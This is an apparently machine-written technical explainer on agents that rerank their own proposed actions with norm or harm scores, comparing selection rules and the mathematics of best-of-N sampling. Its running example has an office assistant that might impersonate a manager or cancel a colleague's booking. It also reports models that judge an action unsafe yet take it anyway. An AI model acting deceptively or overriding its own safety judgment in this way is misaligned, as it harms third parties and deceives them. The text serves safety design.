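# Choosing among a language model's proposed actions with a social-norm or harm score

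## Agents that propose several actions and let a norm model choose

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions. It takes an instruction from a user, plans, calls external tools such as a calendar or an email account, reads the results, and repeats this until the task is done. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) traces both the usefulness and the risk of agents to this cycle, because it produces actions, not only text. In the simplest design, the agent executes the first action the model writes. In another design, the model proposes several actions, a scoring model rates each one for social acceptability or harm, and the agent reorders or discards proposals before acting on one.

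This approach is attractive mostly because developers don't have to retrain the model that proposes actions, and they can replace the scoring model without changing anything else. Its weakness is that it works only if at least one of the proposed actions is worth choosing.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a user tells an office assistant to get a particular meeting room for two o'clock, and a colleague has already booked it. The instruction, the calendar entry and the record of earlier turns make up the agent's situation. From that situation the generator (the language model that proposes actions) writes N candidates, in this case four:

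- A: cancel the colleague's booking
- B: write to the colleague posing as a manager
- C: ask the colleague to swap
- D: do nothing

These four actions are the candidate pool for this decision. One model gives each candidate a task score for how well it serves the user's goal. Another model, the norm scorer, gives each candidate a norm score for how socially acceptable or harmless it is. Higher is better on both scales. A rule then uses both scores to choose an action. It might discard every candidate whose norm score falls below a threshold, rerank the pool by a score and take the top candidate, or multiply the two scores and take the largest product. The agent executes the chosen action, the response from the calendar or the colleague becomes part of the situation, and the loop starts again.

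A and B may well get the room, C gets it only if the colleague agrees, and D harms nobody but does not help get the room. A task score alone would tend to favour A or B, while a norm score alone gives no strong reason to rank C above D. Many designs use an action like D, such as stopping or asking the user, as a safe fallback when no candidate is acceptable.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, built a current version of the whole loop for negotiation, mediation and similar social tasks. Their agent proposes up to four actions and drops duplicates and invalid ones. A world model, which predicts what is likely to follow an action, then lists the other party's probable responses to each remaining action, with a probability for each response and the expected effects on measures such as revenue or privacy. The agent removes actions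 whose predicted downside exceeds the lowest by more than a small margin, and any action that another matches or beats on every measure. The model that proposed the actions then picks one of those left, and the agent executes it unchanged.

The filter in that design compares candidates only with each other, so it still selects an action when all of them score equally badly. The tool-using agent in *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead rejects all the candidates and halts if every one violates the safety constraints. The two designs differ mainly when all the candidates are bad, because the first then takes the least objectionable action and the second takes none.

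Not all systems use two separate scorers. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a language model three candidate actions and instructs it to choose the best one, considering progress, correctness, information gain, safety and compliance together. The model returns the number of its choice and a short reason, but no separate norm score, which makes it harder to tell afterwards how much safety counted against progress. The prompt also forbids the model to rewrite an action, so it cannot improve any of the candidates.

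### Where the candidates come from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. How a program turns those probabilities into text largely decides how different the candidates will be. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set out the usual methods. Temperature sampling divides the model's raw score u for each token by a number t before converting the scores into probabilities,

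p(x) = exp(u_x / t) / Σ_y exp(u_y / t),

and then draws a token at random. Take a step with only two possible tokens, whose probabilities at t = 1 are 0.9 and 0.1. At t = 0.5 the rarer token drops to about 0.01; at t = 2 it rises to 0.25. So a low temperature tends to give N copies of much the same candidate, and a high one buys variety at some cost in sense.

At each step, nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and samples only from that set. It drops the other tokens because tens of thousands of them, each very improbable, together have enough probability to derail a text. With p = 0.9, the rarer token in the example above can never come up at that step, however many candidates the program draws. If the considerate action begins with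 that token, the agent cannot propose it.

Beam search is deterministic. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) describes an algorithm that extends several partial texts side by side, keeps a fixed number of the most probable at each step, and ends with a list of finished texts. Close variants of a sentence have similar probabilities, so the list tends to contain one idea in several wordings. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, lists some remedies, including diverse beam search, which adds a term that favours partial texts unlike the others. Beam search can also get stuck repeating a phrase in long passages. When Holtzman and colleagues ran it with 32 beams on a news story about unicorns, it produced the name of a Mexican university over and over. Such repetition is unlikely in an action of three or four words, but the proposed actions still tend to be similar to one another.

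A developer can also ask the model for a list, with a prompt such as "propose four different actions". The model then writes each item with the earlier ones in its context, which helps it avoid repetition. However, the items are no longer independent samples, and the first idea can influence the rest.

All four methods produce free text, but some agents instead choose from a fixed list of actions. Many robots have a set repertoire of skills, and the planner scores every skill, often together with an affordance, the estimated chance that the agent can carry out an action in its present situation. Some text environments also supply a list. *CWM* (2026) tests a scorer on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of a science laboratory that provides every valid action at each step. The scorer ranks the actions, and the experimenters check whether the correct one would remain if the agent kept only the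 top few.

When an agent chooses from a fixed list, whoever wrote the list has decided in advance everything the agent can do, and the scorer can score every action on it. Free text has no such limit, so no scorer can cover every possible action. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) counts roughly 200 billion possible four-word commands in the adventure game *Zork*. A free-text generator could also propose "Ask the colleague to swap, and offer the larger room on Thursday", which is unlikely to be on anybody's list of skills.

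### What a norm scorer is

The first norm scorers were mostly classifiers, models that sort text into a few categories, trained on crowd workers' judgments. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset that partly covers commonsense morality. Each item in that part describes something a first-person narrator did, and the classifier predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have done it. Crowd workers wrote about 10,000 short items, pairing a clearly wrong act with one that was not. Another 11,000 longer items come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong; the researchers kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. They deliberately left out dilemmas. ETHICS counts "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have good reason to do it.

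*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) presents 292,000 rules of thumb about everyday social behaviour, covering 104,000 situations. Crowd workers read one-line situations, many of them titles from advice columns and confession forums, and wrote rules such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers also labelled the rules and the actions in them, with labels such as how good or bad the action is, how many people would probably agree with the rule, how much social pressure surrounds the action and whether it is legal. The researchers describe the norms as those of English-speaking North America.

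The best-known scorer from this work is Delphi. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.7 million judgments they compiled from ETHICS, Social Chemistry and other datasets. Delphi responds to "helping a friend" with "it's good" and to "helping a friend spread fake news" with "it's bad". It also outputs probabilities for a positive, a neutral and a negative judgment, which an agent's designer can use to make a norm score.

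Such a scorer predicts how a particular group of people would judge a description of an action, not whether the action is right. Its predictions depend on who is in that group. The journal version of the Delphi paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), describes the annotators as mainly educated, white and American. It also reports that Delphi calls eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there find it offensive. The score can also depend on how the agent describes the action. The scorer can distinguish "cancelling a booking", an ordinary office chore, from "cancelling a colleague's booking to take the room" only if the agent includes those details.

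Harm classifiers are another family, with a narrower target. For an agent that writes social media posts, Wan and colleagues used the Perspective API, an online service that estimates how toxic a text is. Higher scores mean more toxic text, so a designer has to invert them to get a norm score. A toxicity classifier suits an agent whose only actions are public messages. In the meeting-room case it would be of little use against B, because a courteous message in a manager's name is deceptive but not toxic.

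Recent systems mostly use a general language model as the scorer, either by prompting it or by training it further. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o assess the candidates for tasks with tools, where toxicity is not very informative. Pham and colleagues instead fine-tuned a small model with 4 billion parameters. To create training data, they froze a simulated conversation, executed the same candidate action 50 times from that point, and recorded the other parties' responses and the outcomes. Unlike Delphi, which learned from people's verdicts on an act, this model learned from the act's simulated results, and a language model judged those the simulation could not score numerically.

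A general language model may recognise that an action is bad and still take it, so a separate selection step may not be redundant. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) puts models in a simulated workspace where they sometimes evaluate a proposed action and sometimes choose the next one, and argues that their safety judgments "fail to govern action". A selection step is one way to make those judgments affect what the agent does, since it can take only the actions that pass.

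### From reranked sentences to chosen actions

The method is older than language model agents. Around 2016, researchers on dialogue systems were generating several replies and reranking them, usually for fluency or accuracy. Work on stories later added social norms. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) contains 12,000 short narratives written by crowd workers, each with a norm, a situation, a person's intention and two actions that fulfil the intention, one following the norm and one breaking it. The two actions resemble C and A in the meeting-room example. The researchers then used a generator to write such actions and a classifier to rank them by how well they fitted the norm and the rest of the story. A year later, Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to steer a story generator sentence by sentence. The generator produced five continuations, and the program kept the one with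 the highest positive probability minus negative probability.

In these experiments, a bad choice produced an unpleasant sentence. In text games, choices also had consequences within the game. Running a scorer as large as Delphi at every move of a game took too much computation, so Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, used its judgments beforehand to give harmful commands less weight in the generator's training. Their method changes which commands the generator proposes instead of choosing among them. Robot planners and agents with real tools came later, and their wrong choices could have effects outside a game, such as cancelling an actual booking.

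The usefulness of the selection step depends on how often the scores and the selection rule pick out a good action when the pool contains one, and on how much less useful the agent becomes as a result. It also depends on how often the pool contains no good action, which selection cannot fix even with good scores. In an example from Emelin and colleagues, James wants to tire out his dog, and the norm is to keep pets on a leash. The top action after reranking has him take the dog on a short walk every day, with no mention of a leash. The classifier may have ranked a better action too low, or the generator may never have written one. These problems have different remedies, but we can't tell from the top action alone which one occurred. Another of their methods, which revises the action instead of ranking alternatives, produced an action that included a leash. Wan and colleagues also use revision,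 having a language model combine and alter candidates after scoring them.

Sometimes a request goes unfulfilled because no safe action would fulfil it, not because the scorer or generator failed. *AURA-Eval* (2026) pairs scenarios that share a goal and a setting, but only one scenario in each pair has a safe action that would fulfil the request. In the other, stopping or asking is the right outcome, and a larger pool would not help. Where such an action does exist, success depends on coverage, the chance that the pool contains at least one action that is both useful and acceptable. If the office assistant's generator tends to work around people and proposes only A, B and D, even an oracle scorer, which reads the correct labels directly, can do no better than D. That leaves the user without the room, although the colleague might have been glad to swap.

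## Ways of combining a task score with a norm score

Once every candidate has a task score and a norm score, the agent needs a rule that turns the two numbers into one choice. Write q(a) for the task score of candidate a and n(a) for its norm score, both between 0 and 1. Suppose the meeting-room candidates have these scores, which are only illustrative:

| Candidate | q | n |
|---|---|---|
| A: cancel the colleague's booking | 0.90 | 0.10 |
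| B: write to the colleague posing as a manager | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| C: ask the colleague to swap | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| D: do nothing | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Most people would want the assistant to choose C. Six common rules lead to different choices from the same numbers, and those choices differ in another way if the generator never proposes C.

| Rule | Choice from A, B, C, D | Choice from A, B, D |
|---|---|---|
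| Highest norm score | D | D |
| Discard if n < 0.5, then highest q | C | D |
| Subtract 0.5 from q if n < 0.5, then highest result | C | A |
| Weighted average, weight 0.2 on n | A | A |
| Product of q and n | C | B |
| Risk cap, 0.10 above the risk of D | C (71%) or D (29%) | D (86%) or B (14%) |

The last rule draws its action at random, with the probabilities shown.

### Norm score alone, thresholds and penalties

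The simplest rule is to choose the candidate with the largest n(a), which here is D. This will often be the action that does least, because inaction seldom offends anyone. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many points this rule loses in text games whose choices carry ethical labels. An agent trained only to score points earned about 30% of those available. When ethical classifiers alone chose its actions, it earned 11.9%, about the same as the 12.0% earned by an agent choosing at random.

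A threshold rule first discards and then ranks:

choose the largest q(a) among candidates with n(a) ≥ τ.

With τ = 0.5, A and B drop out and C beats D. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google dialogue model that similarly discarded replies whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, then ranked the rest by 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting). Some training rewards also count usefulness only if an answer is safe. In *SAVeR²* (2026), an answer that fails the safety checks earns 0, a safe answer earns 0.5, and a safe and useful one earns 1.

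A threshold ignores how far a candidate's norm score exceeds it. If τ is 0.25, B passes and wins on its task score of 0.80, although C is far more acceptable. If τ is 0.9, only D is left. The choice of action therefore depends heavily on the cut-off, which a developer can set using labelled examples. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this for a robot planner, with the language model's confidence in each candidate step as the score. They collected 400 scenarios, labelled the correct step in each, and set the cut-off so that the correct step would pass in a chosen share of new scenarios. The robot acts if exactly one candidate passes and otherwise asks a person. This method, conformal prediction, keeps the chosen success rate even if the confidence scores are poor, because poor scores only make the robot ask more often. It assumes that new scenarios resemble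 the labelled ones and that the person answers correctly. A developer could set a norm threshold in the same way, using examples labelled for acceptability.

A fixed penalty is milder than discarding:

choose the largest q(a) − λ · [n(a) < τ],

where the bracket equals 1 if the norm score is below the threshold and 0 if it isn't. Mujtaba and colleagues compare their method with an earlier agent of this type, which subtracts the penalty from its estimate of future game points. With τ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, A falls to 0.40 and C wins with 0.60. With λ = 0.2, A keeps 0.70 and wins. The penalty acts as a price, and a sufficiently useful action can pay it. In the pool without C, λ has to exceed 0.85 before D beats A. If every candidate falls below the threshold, they all pay the same price and the most useful one wins, however bad it is. A designer can also make the penalty grow with the harm score,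 and researchers have compared the two versions in the Jiminy Cricket text games.

### Weighted averages

A weighted average gives each score a share of the decision:

choose the largest (1 − w) · q(a) + w · n(a).

With w = 0.2, A gets 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74, B gets 0.70, C gets 0.65 and D gets 0.24, so the agent cancels the booking. C wins at any weight between about 0.29 and 0.80, so the rule can work, but the right weight depends on which actions are proposed. If C is available, the agent chooses it at both w = 0.4 and w = 0.6. Without C, it chooses B at w = 0.4 and D at w = 0.6, and the user's colleagues would probably prefer D.

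The main weakness of averaging is that a high score on one property can make up for a low score on the other. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from training. One response has a 0.9 chance of beating a reference answer on helpfulness and a 0.9 chance on harmlessness. Another has 0.45 on one property and 0.99 on the other. Reward models usually work in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper limit, and these add up to almost exactly the same total for both responses. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second.

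Scale also matters, since the score with the wider range dominates a sum. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, describes one remedy. During training, the developers rescaled the preference reward and the rule reward by their running means and standard deviations before adding them. Mujtaba and colleagues turn both scores into probabilities over the available actions and mix those:

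π(a) = (1 − α) · P_task(a) + α · P_norm(a).

This puts the two scores on one scale, but the norm scores now sum to one across the available actions. Each norm score therefore rates an action only relative to the others, so four bad actions get the same total probability as four good ones.

Some designers keep the sum and make the safety weight very large. The training reward in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) adds safety, helpfulness and efficiency and subtracts a penalty for needless refusals. Its weights make safety dominate because the efficiency term in an earlier reward had discouraged the model from asking clarifying questions in risky situations. If the safety score is either 0 or 1, a large enough weight makes the sum act as a threshold. If the scores are graded, the sum ranks actions almost as the norm score alone would, and at w = 0.9 the meeting-room agent does nothing.

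### The product rule

The product rule multiplies the scores:

choose the largest q(a) · n(a).

C gets 0.51, B 0.24, A 0.09 and D 0.05. A low score of either kind lowers the product, so the rule avoids both the rude actions and the useless one.

The best-known use of multiplication in agents is SayCan, a robot system described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022). It uses an affordance score in place of a norm score. For every skill on a fixed list, a language model gives the probability that the skill's description is the right next step for the instruction. A second model gives the affordance score, which is the probability that the robot can complete the skill. The program multiplies the two, executes the skill with the largest product, adds it to the text of the plan, and repeats until "done" has the largest product. Using affordances nearly doubled performance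 over planners without them.

Ahn and colleagues assume that a skill makes progress with the probability the language model gives if the robot completes it, and makes none if the robot fails. The chance of progress is then that probability multiplied by the probability that the robot completes the skill. The same argument, with "is acceptable" in place of "can be completed", gives the chance that an action is both useful and acceptable.

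The analogy is imperfect, however. A robot that fails to pick up a sponge has lost some time, whereas a deceptive message may get the room and harm the colleague as well. The product gives an outcome value 1 if it is useful and acceptable and value 0 in every other case, so deceiving somebody costs no more than achieving nothing. Suppose instead that an unacceptable outcome has value −c. The expected value is then

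q(a) · n(a) − c · (1 − n(a)).

In the pool without C, B has a higher plain product (0.24) than D (0.05). With the extra term, even a modest penalty for harm reverses this order, since D scores higher when c exceeds about 0.28.

Sparrow used a variant to choose among eight replies. Its score was

σ(R − R̄) × (n₁ · n₂ · … · n_k)^(1/k),

where R is the reply's preference score, R̄ is the average preference score, σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and each n is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of k rules. The exponent 1/k makes the second factor a geometric mean, which stops the score from shrinking as the list of rules grows. It also weakens each rule. With 20 rules, a reply that certainly follows 19 and has a 1% chance of following the last still gets a factor of 0.79.

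*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward that OpenAI used in training GPT-5, which multiplies a response's helpfulness by its safety. Safety is 1 for a response that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for borderline cases, so it measures severity rather than probability. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as offering a safe alternative to what the user asked for.

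That last detail is also useful for agents. "Do nothing" has a task score of 0.05, but a fallback that lists the rooms still free at two o'clock might score 0.30. The product of its task and norm scores would be about 0.30, so it would beat B even in the pool without C.

### What the product assumes

Multiplying the task score by the norm score gives the probability that an action is both useful and acceptable, but only if the two judgments are independent given the situation and the action. Wang and colleagues state this assumption and note that without it, the separate scores cannot determine the joint probability. Usefulness and acceptability can still be correlated across actions, as long as learning that a given action is useful would not change the estimated probability that it is acceptable.

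The independence assumption may fail for B. Posing as a manager may be acceptable mainly when the colleague takes it as a joke, and then it does not get the room. The joint probability could then be as low as 0.10 instead of 0.24. In general, it lies between q + n − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of q and n. For C the range is 0.45 to 0.60, and no other candidate can exceed 0.30, so C has the highest joint probability whatever the dependence. The assumption matters mostly when the products are close.

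Calibration matters more in this example. In *Combining Independent Modules to Solve Multiple-choice Synonym and Analogy Problems*, Turney, Bigham and colleagues call a scorer calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Suppose a norm scorer ranks the four actions correctly but gives them similar scores of 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.62. Multiplying these by the task scores gives 0.41, 0.40, 0.36 and 0.03, so the agent cancels the booking. With a threshold of 0.55, it would still choose C. The product needs the distances between scores to be right as well as their order, while a threshold needs only the right order and a sensible cut-off.

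A safety model can be well calibrated on average and still make serious errors. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured the average gap between a safety model's stated probabilities and how often it was right. The gap was 0.014 for Jev, a commercial safety judge, and about 0.05 for two open classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard. Yet Jev rated 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe with a confidence of at least 0.93. Multiplying a task score by such a high confidence lowers it by at most 7%, so the product gives almost no protection against such errors, and a threshold of 0.5 gives none.

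Researchers also multiply probabilities to pool evidence from several classifiers that answer the same question. *On the Product Rule for Classification Problems* (Cicconet, 2013) derives this rule by assuming equal prior probabilities and conditional independence. It cites work in which the product did better than the sum at recognising guitar chords but worse at verifying identity from faces and voices. On synonym questions, Turney and colleagues found no significant difference between a weighted sum, a product and a product with exponents (80% to 82% correct). These results are weak evidence about task and norm scores, which answer different questions, but the methods for fixing problems with products still apply. For instance, Turney and colleagues mix an overconfident model's output with equal probabilities for all answers before multiplying, which prevents any single model from ruling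 out an answer.

### Weights and vetoes in a product

Taking logarithms shows how the product weighs the scores:

log(q · n) = log q + log n.

The rule adds the logs of the two scores without weighting them, so halving either score lowers the total by the same amount. A designer who wants norms to count for more can raise the norm score to a power β greater than 1, which gives log q + β log n. Wang and colleagues use a similar exponent, 1/γ, to set how strongly training favours good outputs. In the pool without C, squaring the norm score still leaves B ahead of D (0.072 against 0.049). Cubing it puts D ahead (0.049 against 0.022), and with C back in the pool the cubed rule still chooses C. The exponent needed to put D ahead depends on the invented scores, but a developer could tune β on labelled pools, as with a threshold.

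A product acts as a veto only when one of the scores is at or near zero. People sometimes describe it as a veto because a zero in either score makes the product zero, but B still beats D until B's norm score falls below about 0.06. This threshold also depends on the other candidates, because an action with a worse norm score can beat a less useful fallback.

A product also only ranks the actions. If every norm score in the pool were ten times smaller, every product would be too, and the choice would be the same, whereas a norm-score threshold of 0.5 would reject the entire pool. A developer could set a minimum for the product, but a product of 0.24 could come from B (0.80 × 0.30) or from a harmless action that does little for the task (0.25 × 0.96). A clearer method is to set the minimum on the norm score and then rank the remaining actions by their products. This method chooses C when C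 is available and D when it isn't.

### When the task score is a likelihood

Many agents have no separate model of usefulness and use the generator's probability for a candidate action as its task score. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. If each token has probability 0.5, a 4-token action gets 0.0625 and a 12-token action gets about 0.0002, 256 times less. Among the meeting-room scores, the largest norm score is only about ten times the smallest, so it could not make up the difference. This may penalize considerate actions most, because explaining or offering something in return takes more words.

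One fix is to average over tokens. *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (2024) compares the arithmetic mean, the minimum and the geometric mean (a length-normalised product) of the token probabilities. On command-line tasks, the arithmetic mean did best with 24% success, against 22% for the geometric mean and 18% for the minimum. On a shopping website, where the program scored whole sequences of actions, the minimum did best with 33%, and the geometric mean reached 17%. These results come from a single run on development data, but they suggest that no one formula suits every task.

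Ren and colleagues avoid the problem by posing a multiple-choice question. The model first writes four different candidates, and the program labels them A to D and adds "E) an option not listed here". Each candidate's score is the probability of its letter, so length no longer matters. Option E also lets the model assign probability to rejecting the whole list, which scoring the four sentences separately would not allow.

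Likelihood causes another problem if the candidates are samples from the same generator. By Bayes' rule, as Wang and colleagues write it, the probability of an action given that it is good is proportional to

p(a) · p(good | a),

where p(a) is the generator's probability for the action. Sampling already supplies the first factor, because likely actions turn up more often. A program that multiplies the score by p(a) as well counts it twice. Suppose the generator writes a rude action 80% of the time and a considerate one 20% of the time, with norm scores of 0.30 and 0.85. Counting the likelihood once gives the rude action 59% of the weight, and counting it twice gives it 85%. *LaMDA* mentions an example from before the safety filter: the untuned model drew 16 replies and ranked them by log-likelihood and length. SayCan does not double count, because its skills come from a fixed list, not from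 sampling.

A likelihood can also outweigh the other factor. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) includes a baseline that multiplies the generator's likelihood by a model's probability that the answer is correct. On 221 multiple-choice questions about helpful, honest and harmless answers, this baseline had exactly the same accuracy as the likelihood alone for four of the five models. The second factor was probably too small to change many choices.

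### Maximum usefulness under a risk cap

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's own method looks for the most useful choice whose average risk stays within a budget. They derive it from a game in which a model must commit to a reply without knowing whether the user is well-meaning or malicious. For each request, the program works as follows:

1. It collects the candidates and adds a safe fallback, such as a refusal.
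2. It asks a language model two yes-or-no questions about each one: does it answer the request well, and is it potentially harmful? The logarithms of the two probabilities of "yes" are the helpfulness score h and the risk score s. A higher s is worse, unlike a norm score.
3. It subtracts the fallback's scores, which gives each candidate a gain in helpfulness, M = h − h_fallback, and an extra risk, Δ = s − s_fallback. Both are zero for the fallback.
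4. It finds the probabilities π that maximise the average gain, Σ π_i M_i, while keeping the average extra risk, Σ π_i Δ_i, at or below a budget T. Because the objective and the limit are both weighted sums, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.
5. It draws one candidate with those probabilities, or returns the fallback if no solution exists.

The meeting-room case illustrates the fourth step. For simplicity, this example uses plain scores instead of logarithms, with 1 − n as the risk and D as the fallback. C gains 0.55 over D at an extra risk of 0.14, B gains 0.75 at 0.69, and A gains 0.85 at 0.89. With T = 0.10, C alone exceeds the risk limit, so the best solution is to choose C with probability 0.71 and D otherwise. With T = 0.20, C alone is below the limit, and the best solution is to choose A with probability 0.08 and C otherwise. If C is unavailable and T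 = 0.10, the agent sends the deceptive message, B, about one time in seven.

So the cap limits average risk but does not forbid any particular action. That may be reasonable for borderline chatbot replies, but it is harder to defend when one of the actions is cancelling somebody's booking. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also suggest taking the most probable candidate instead of drawing at random, for developers who need repeatable behaviour, but this can break the cap. For example, without C and with T = 0.40, B has probability 0.58, so the agent would always choose B, at an extra risk of 0.69.

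If no risk score is off by more than ε, lowering the budget by 2ε guarantees that the true average risk stays within the original limit, because each Δ is a difference of two scores. A strict cap is sensitive to small errors because the best solution usually lies right at the limit, so in some experiments the researchers replaced the cap with a penalty that rises smoothly around the limit and allows small violations.

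Across five models and four benchmarks, the method was best or joint best in 14 of 20 cases. One benchmark, SORRY-Bench, has 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 ready-made responses that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. With LLaMA-2-7B scoring the responses, the method chose an unsafe one with probability 0.05, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative. With the smallest model, the probability was 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the best alternative. The researchers attributed this to that model's poorly calibrated scores.

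They also compared the cap with thresholds on the same benchmark, using Llama-Guard-3's risk scores for both. The cap chose a safe response for 419 of the 440 requests. Discarding responses at a risk threshold of 0.5 and then taking the most helpful one left did so for 284. For the strictest threshold, 0.1, the paper gives 338 in its text and 392 in a table, so the cap led by either 81 requests or 27. However, the 0.1 threshold put less probability on unsafe responses than the cap did, 0.11 against 0.16.

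Much of the cap's success here came from the choice of budget. The researchers used T = −2, so the chosen mixture had to score as less risky than the fallback. The fallback then fails the cap and is used only as a last resort. At T = 0, the lowest value in the theory, the method chose a safe response for only 262 requests, fewer than the ordinary threshold of 0.5 did. At T = −5 it did so for 436, the same number as taking the response with the best safety score. The cap therefore needs tuning as much as a threshold does.

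The cap also needs candidates that differ in risk. In another test, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh wrote four responses to each of 100 everyday requests, using different instructions for variety, from "maximally detailed" to "safety-first". Nearly all the responses were still low in risk. On the 50 plainly harmless requests, the responses chosen with the cap beat a reference answer 93% of the time, compared with 95% for a threshold and 97% for taking the most helpful response.

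## What the mathematics of sampling says a reranker can and cannot do

None of these rules can choose an action that the generator did not propose. A larger candidate pool is more likely to contain a good action, but it also gives a fallible norm scorer more chances to accept a bad one. We can calculate the size of each effect with elementary probability.

### Coverage and blind spots

Suppose that in a given situation the generator writes an action that is both useful and acceptable with probability p, and that the program draws N candidates independently. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

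coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p = 0.2, the probability that every candidate fails is 11% for N = 10 and 1% for N = 20. For a 95% chance that at least one candidate succeeds, N must be 14 if p is 0.2 and 299 if p is 0.01.

These figures apply to one situation, and p usually differs between situations. Suppose it is 0.4 in half of them and 0 in the other half. The average is still 0.2, but ten draws now fail about 50% of the time, almost never in the first half and always in the second. More samples can reduce the few failures in the first half, which come from unlucky draws, but they can't help in the second, where the generator never writes a good action. For a given average p, variation between situations never lowers the overall failure rate, because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p.

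In many situations, the probability p that a sampled action is acceptable may be tiny but not zero. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyzed this case in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* In any single situation, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of candidates, N. But if the density of situations near p = 0 behaves like C · p^(b−1), the average failure rate across situations falls only as a power of N, roughly C · Γ(b) · N^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function. With b = 1/2, halving the failure rate takes four times as many candidates, and with b = 1/4 it takes sixteen times as many. The theorem assumes that attempts are independent and that no fraction of situations has p exactly zero. If some did, the average failure rate could not fall below that fraction, however many candidates were sampled.

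In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves mathematics problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The share solved eventually reaches 98%, but only with thousands of attempts per problem. For an agent that can sample only ten candidates per decision, a success probability of 0.001 is practically zero, since all ten fail 99% of the time.

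A second generator helps only if it does better in the situations where the first one still fails. Iyengar proves this for a perfect scorer and also finds that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates per problem. Mixing the two models raised coverage by 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 5 if their failures had been independent. Changing the prompt may help more than adding a similar model, because a prompt that asks for cooperative options can change p itself.

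### How far selection can shift the generator's behaviour

Let π(y) be the probability that one draw from the generator is action y. Best-of-N can return y only if at least one of the N draws is y. The probability of that is at most N · π(y), the sum of the probabilities for the separate draws. Best-of-N can therefore raise any action's probability at most N-fold, whichever scorer it uses. If one draw in 1,000 is "ask the colleague to swap", an agent that draws ten candidates will choose that action in at most one decision in 100.

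This argument also works for groups of actions. The chance that the pool contains at least one useful and acceptable action is the coverage, so even an oracle scorer cannot succeed more often than that. The bound also limits harm. If a disastrous action has a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled each time, an agent choosing among ten candidates will take it in at most one decision in 100,000. Neither limit applies to an agent that scores every skill on a fixed list, as SayCan does, because it does not sample its candidates.

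Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability, assuming that there are finitely many actions and no two have the same score:

π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. F(y)^N is therefore the probability that all N draws score at or below y. Subtracting F⁻(y)^N removes the cases in which they all score below y, leaving the probability that y is the top-scoring draw. For the lowest-ranked action, F⁻ is zero, so its probability drops from π(y) to π(y)^N. If the generator produces that action half the time, best-of-ten returns it about once in 1,000 decisions. Reranking with a good scorer is much better at removing a common bad action than at promoting a rare good one.

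The Kullback–Leibler divergence summarises the overall shift. It is the average, over the actions that best-of-N returns, of the logarithm of each action's new probability divided by its old one. Beirami and colleagues prove that

divergence from the generator ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 10 the bound is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so selection makes the returned actions, on a geometric average, at most about four times as likely as they were before. For N = 100 the bound is 3.62 nats. Developers often want a small divergence because it suggests the agent has kept the generator's abilities, but the agent will also have kept most of the generator's biases.

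The formula comes from replacing each draw by its rank u, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest of N ranks has density N · u^(N−1), and the divergence of that density from the uniform one is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. This calculation assumes that draws never repeat. Earlier papers had treated the formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. The true divergence is at most 2N(N − 1)δ below it, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely action. For N > 1, the bound becomes exact only in the limit as δ approaches 0, and it is nearly exact when N²δ is much smaller than 1.

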